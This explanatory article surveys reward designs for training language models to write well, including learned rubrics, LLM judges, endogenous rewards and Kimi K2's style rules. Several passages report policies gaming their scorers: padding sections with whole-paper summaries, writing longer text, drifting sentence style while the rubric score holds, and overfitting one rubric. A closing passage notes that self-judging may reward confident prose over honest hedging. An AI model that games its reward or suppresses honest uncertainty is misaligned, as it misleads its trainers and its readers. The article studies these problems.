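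Still, other evidence suggests that judges can be biased towards model prose. In one set of comparisons between human and AI writing, from a 2025 benchmark by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the labels favoured the human text, but GPT-4o chose it only 7.5 per cent of the time. A newer model, o3, chose it 67.7 per cent of the time, so the bias varies a great deal between judges.

The rubrics in the Meta study failed for a clearer reason. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so the models scored well by packing a summary of the whole paper into each section, while the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. The coverage rewards described earlier have the same weakness, because a list of required points favours text that includes as much as possible.

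### Learning a rubric from expert text

Li and colleagues tried to correct the judge by searching for rubrics that score expert text above model text. They did not edit the rubrics themselves. They edited the instructions that tell a language model how to write a rubric for a given paper. Each rubric has four to six criteria, which a judge scores separately from 0 to 10. The total is

score = length factor × Σ wᵢsᵢ

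where sᵢ is the score on a criterion and wᵢ is its weight. The length factor is 1 when a section has between 88 and 115 per cent of the target number of words, and falls quickly to zero outside that range.

Another model, Kimi K2.6, rewrote the instructions in each round to widen the average gap between the expert and model scores. It received the current average gap, the examples with the worst gaps and the judge's one-line reasons. It was told to widen the gap for reasons of genuine quality, and it never received the texts themselves, which made it harder to reward superficial quirks of human writing.

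The search used eight papers, with five more held out to check the result. On the held-out papers, the gap in average score (expert sections minus the model's sections) rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. The expert sections' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three-quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections.

The researchers then used the rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, with GRPO on about 2,240 missing sections from 561 papers. They next searched for new rubrics that could still distinguish the experts' writing from the trained model's, trained again, and searched once more. The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a critic improve by competing. It is meant to stop when the search can no longer find rubrics that distinguish the two.

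### What the training changed

The table shows scores on the rubrics from each search, scaled so that the human originals get 10. GPT-5.6 assigned the scores, and a different judge supplied the training reward.

| Writer | Rubrics from search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on search 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on searches 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
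| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Training on the rubrics from search 1 raised the model's score on those rubrics well above the human level, but its score on the next set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and its score on the last set did not change. The model had learned to satisfy one description of good writing and had become somewhat worse at satisfying another. The additional training reversed that decline and raised the score on the last set to 9.6, which equals the score of Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model overall. The result on the last set is the best evidence of a general improvement, because the model never trained on those rubrics.

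Li and colleagues rank writers by the lowest of their three scores. The trained model comes first, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but this ranking favours it because it trained on two of the three sets. The rubrics are also an unreliable measure of expertise. Search 2 was meant to find rubrics on which experts win, yet eight of the ten models tested scored higher than the human originals on the set from that search.

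The team also compared the trained model with the untrained Qwen model in blind tests. They preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its story continuations by 19 to 1, margins that are very unlikely to be luck. In the paper test, the researchers judged sections of their own papers, so they knew the content thoroughly. But they had also designed the training and knew what it was supposed to change, so they may have recognised the trained model's more selective sections without a label. The tests don't show that the trained model writes as well as an expert or a leading commercial model, because they compared it only with the untrained one.

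For the stories, the model read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel and wrote the next 300. The rubrics were based on expert texts from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and these prizes are much better evidence of quality than a model's rating. After one round of training, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best of the other models. The researchers noticed that the untrained model ignored the author's style and used poor similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth".

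On Wikipedia articles, the method raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the judge that supplied the reward was too weak. The task may also explain the result. A paper section can draw on the rest of the paper, but here the model had only the article's title and the section heading. It may not have known the facts it needed, and rewarding a better style can't supply them.

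### Longer sentences and a second reward

As a side effect, the story training raised average sentence length from 13 to 27 words and led the model to use fewer paragraphs and far more semicolons. The rubric judge did not penalise these changes. Li and colleagues corrected them with a short program that measures 12 features of the text and compares each with the human continuation. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the human value, and the mark falls steadily between one and four standard deviations. The new reward is the rubric score multiplied by the average mark.

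| Feature of the stories | Human | Untrained | Rubric reward | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Questions and exclamations per 100 words | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The judge's rubric score was 8.2 with or without the correction, even though the correction made a large change that any reader would notice. The program can easily correct features that a developer has thought to count, but it had little effect on questions and exclamations, and it doesn't affect what the sentences convey.

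In preliminary experiments without a target length, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it. Learning better criteria had not removed the bias toward longer text, so the researchers also set a target length for every task. The models then spent much of their reasoning counting words.

### Whether expert-like text has more substance

A rubric that separates expert writing from model writing may measure differences other than substance. The best instructions from the first search, which Li and colleagues print in full, put most weight on keeping to the section's purpose.

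| Criterion | Weight | What loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.35–0.40 | Accurate material that belongs in another section |
| Selection | 0.25–0.30 | Lists of keywords, minor points made to look important |
| Conciseness | 0.15–0.20 | Padding, universal truths, repetition |
| Precise details | 0.10–0.15 | Vague paraphrase that would fit any paper, or excessive detail |

The last two criteria come closest to measuring emptiness, and together they carry between a quarter and about a third of the weight. The scope criterion can work against them because, under its instructions, generic text loses no points if it stays within scope, and specific but misplaced text counts as worse than generic text.

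An abstract is allowed to mention broad gains but not exact results, and a single violation should limit every criterion to 5 points. An otherwise excellent abstract that says a method cut errors from 12 to 7 per cent could therefore score at most 5.0. A vaguer abstract that gets 10 for scope (weight 0.40), 6 for selection (0.30), 6 for conciseness (0.15) and 3 for precise details (0.15) would score 7.15. Yet the exact result may be the most useful part for the many people who read only the abstract.

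However, someone who reads the whole paper will find the figures in the results section, so repeating them in the introduction and conclusion only takes up their time. In their blind comparison, the researchers found that the untrained model included too many unnecessary details, such as numerical results. Leaving out accurate material can give someone reading the whole paper more useful information per word. Whether the learned rubrics reward substance therefore depends on who is reading and what else they will read.

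Accuracy also became less prominent in the rubric. The original instructions called for a rubric that scores text on its faithfulness to the paper. The learned version mentions hallucination only in its description of a zero score for selection. Because the search was for differences between experts and models, it did not favour keeping a criterion on which both did well. But a policy can change during training, so a criterion that didn't matter at the start may be needed later.

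In Li and colleagues' results, human papers outscored GPT-5.6's text on the rubrics by 1.39 points in the best-written group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. This suggests that the rubrics measure quality and not just human authorship. But if the groups came from the same kind of model ratings that the team used to select papers, the result mainly shows that two automatic judges give similar ratings. A more direct test would give readers versions of equal length and ask what they learned from each.

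### Selecting edits instead of training on the score

Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model, trained on expert edits, to choose among revisions. An editing model revised each of 100 drafts 20 times, each time marking weak passages, such as clichés and needless exposition, and rewriting them. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below the draft, then asked professional writers to rank the draft, a random surviving revision and the highest-scoring one.

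The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting the highest-scoring edit rather than from editing itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a policy on the score. Selecting from 20 candidates gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a scorer than thousands of training steps would, so the result doesn't show that the score would be safe as a training reward.

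### Rewards for specific and useful feedback

Specificity is easier to define when a text has one clear job. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to comment on short stories. Ordinary prompting often produces remarks that would suit any story, for example that the text "could benefit from clearer sentence structure". Their reward is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

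- priority, or whether the feedback addresses the story's most serious problem
- specificity, or whether it is tailored to this story and would not fit others
- actionability, or whether following it would improve the story.

Like the vacuity test described earlier, this reward directly targets a form of emptiness. Each score is predicted by a separate small encoder trained on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The predictions' correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. Specificity is probably the easiest to predict because a comment specific to one story usually mentions its characters and events. Priority is about finding the most serious problem, which requires judgement about the story.

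After GRPO training, the models gave feedback that human and LLM judges preferred to that of several competitors, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stahl and colleagues found that actionability contributed most to this preference. A comment can name every character without suggesting anything the writer could do, so rewarding specificity alone would probably have achieved less.

The scorers were less accurate on the feedback in the final human evaluation. Their scores correlated with people's ratings of overall constructiveness at 0.43, slightly better than the 0.38 for a group of LLM judges.

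### Correcting a reward for predictable text

A model can also supply its own reward, with no judge or human labels. One method fine-tunes a model on good writing, then rewards each token by the log probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to it. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leads to stock phrases because the reward at every point in the text is highest for the most probable token. A policy that maximised this reward would always write the most predictable continuation.

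Their correction adds a bonus for tokens that the specialist likes more than the original model did:

r = log p_s + k(1 − p_s)^λ · log(p_s / p_b)

Here p_s is the specialist's probability for the token and p_b is the original model's. The constant k sets the size of the bonus, and λ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks as the token becomes more predictable. With k and λ both set to 1 and natural logarithms, a safe token with p_s = 0.90 and p_b = 0.85 scores −0.11 without the correction and −0.10 with it. The correction raises the score of a more distinctive token, with p_s = 0.30 and p_b = 0.05, from −1.20 to 0.05, which is higher than the safe token's score.

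Both rewards produced modest gains. On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 83.1 after fine-tuning, 84.5 after training on the uncorrected reward and 86.3 with the correction. On literature and arts, the scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8. LLM judges gave all of these scores. The uncorrected reward did not ruin the writing, though the theory might suggest it would. This may be because training stopped long before its limit.

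The corrected reward measures how typical a word is of good writing in the specialist's training data. Like the entropy measure described earlier, it doesn't measure whether the word is true or whether the reader needs it.

### Competing with stronger answers

Other methods leave the definition of good writing to a judge and try to make its decision easier. In *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a reference and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. When the policy beats a reference, the researchers replace that reference with a slightly better one, so the comparisons stay informative as the policy improves. The judge tends to prefer whichever text it reads first, so the researchers always put the policy's answer second to make winning harder. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on three writing tests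 rose from 82.2 to 84.5.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, add a reward for useful revision. Before answering, the model drafts, criticises and corrects its own text. A correction earns +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable solution and appears in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. Only answers that win or tie against the reference have this average, R_p, included:

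R = αR_a + (1 − α)R_p

where R_a is the result of the comparison and α sets its weight. The condition prevents a policy from earning credit for impressive revisions that lead to a bad answer. It can also produce odd results. With α at 0.5, an answer that ties but contains only useless corrections scores −0.25, while an answer that loses scores 0. On WritingBench, a test covering six domains, the revision reward raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 82.2 to 83.8.

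Scores on these tests depend heavily on how researchers run them. Lei and colleagues report 87.2 on WritingBench for their model, while Liu and colleagues report 78.2 for what appears to be the same model. That difference is much larger than the gain from either method. The judges are also imperfect. The judge in *Writing-RL* had an agreement of 0.75 with people, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports 68 per cent for a judge of story creativity that its team also used for training. Neither figure separates substance from style, so a policy could raise its score by improving either one.

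### Style rules in a released model

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published the style rules behind one of its released models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that learned partly by judging its own outputs. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer. In a post about the model, Kimi gives writing a research report as an example of a task without such a check. For such tasks, the model compares its own answers using rubrics. Moonshot keeps training the model's judgement on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that its judgement will also improve on the others.

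Two of the rules target empty text. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request. Both faults are specific enough for a judge to find in the wording, but as with a puffery classifier, a model can satisfy the rules without adding any facts.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the subject is ambiguous. They reward a clear, single recommendation, and the rule against empty self-commentary also penalises honest hedging, such as a model saying that its answer might be wrong. Self-judging could reinforce the problem, because a model that overrates confident prose would give higher scores to its own most confident answers. Training the judge on mathematics and code may not correct this, since those tasks seldom require expressing doubt.
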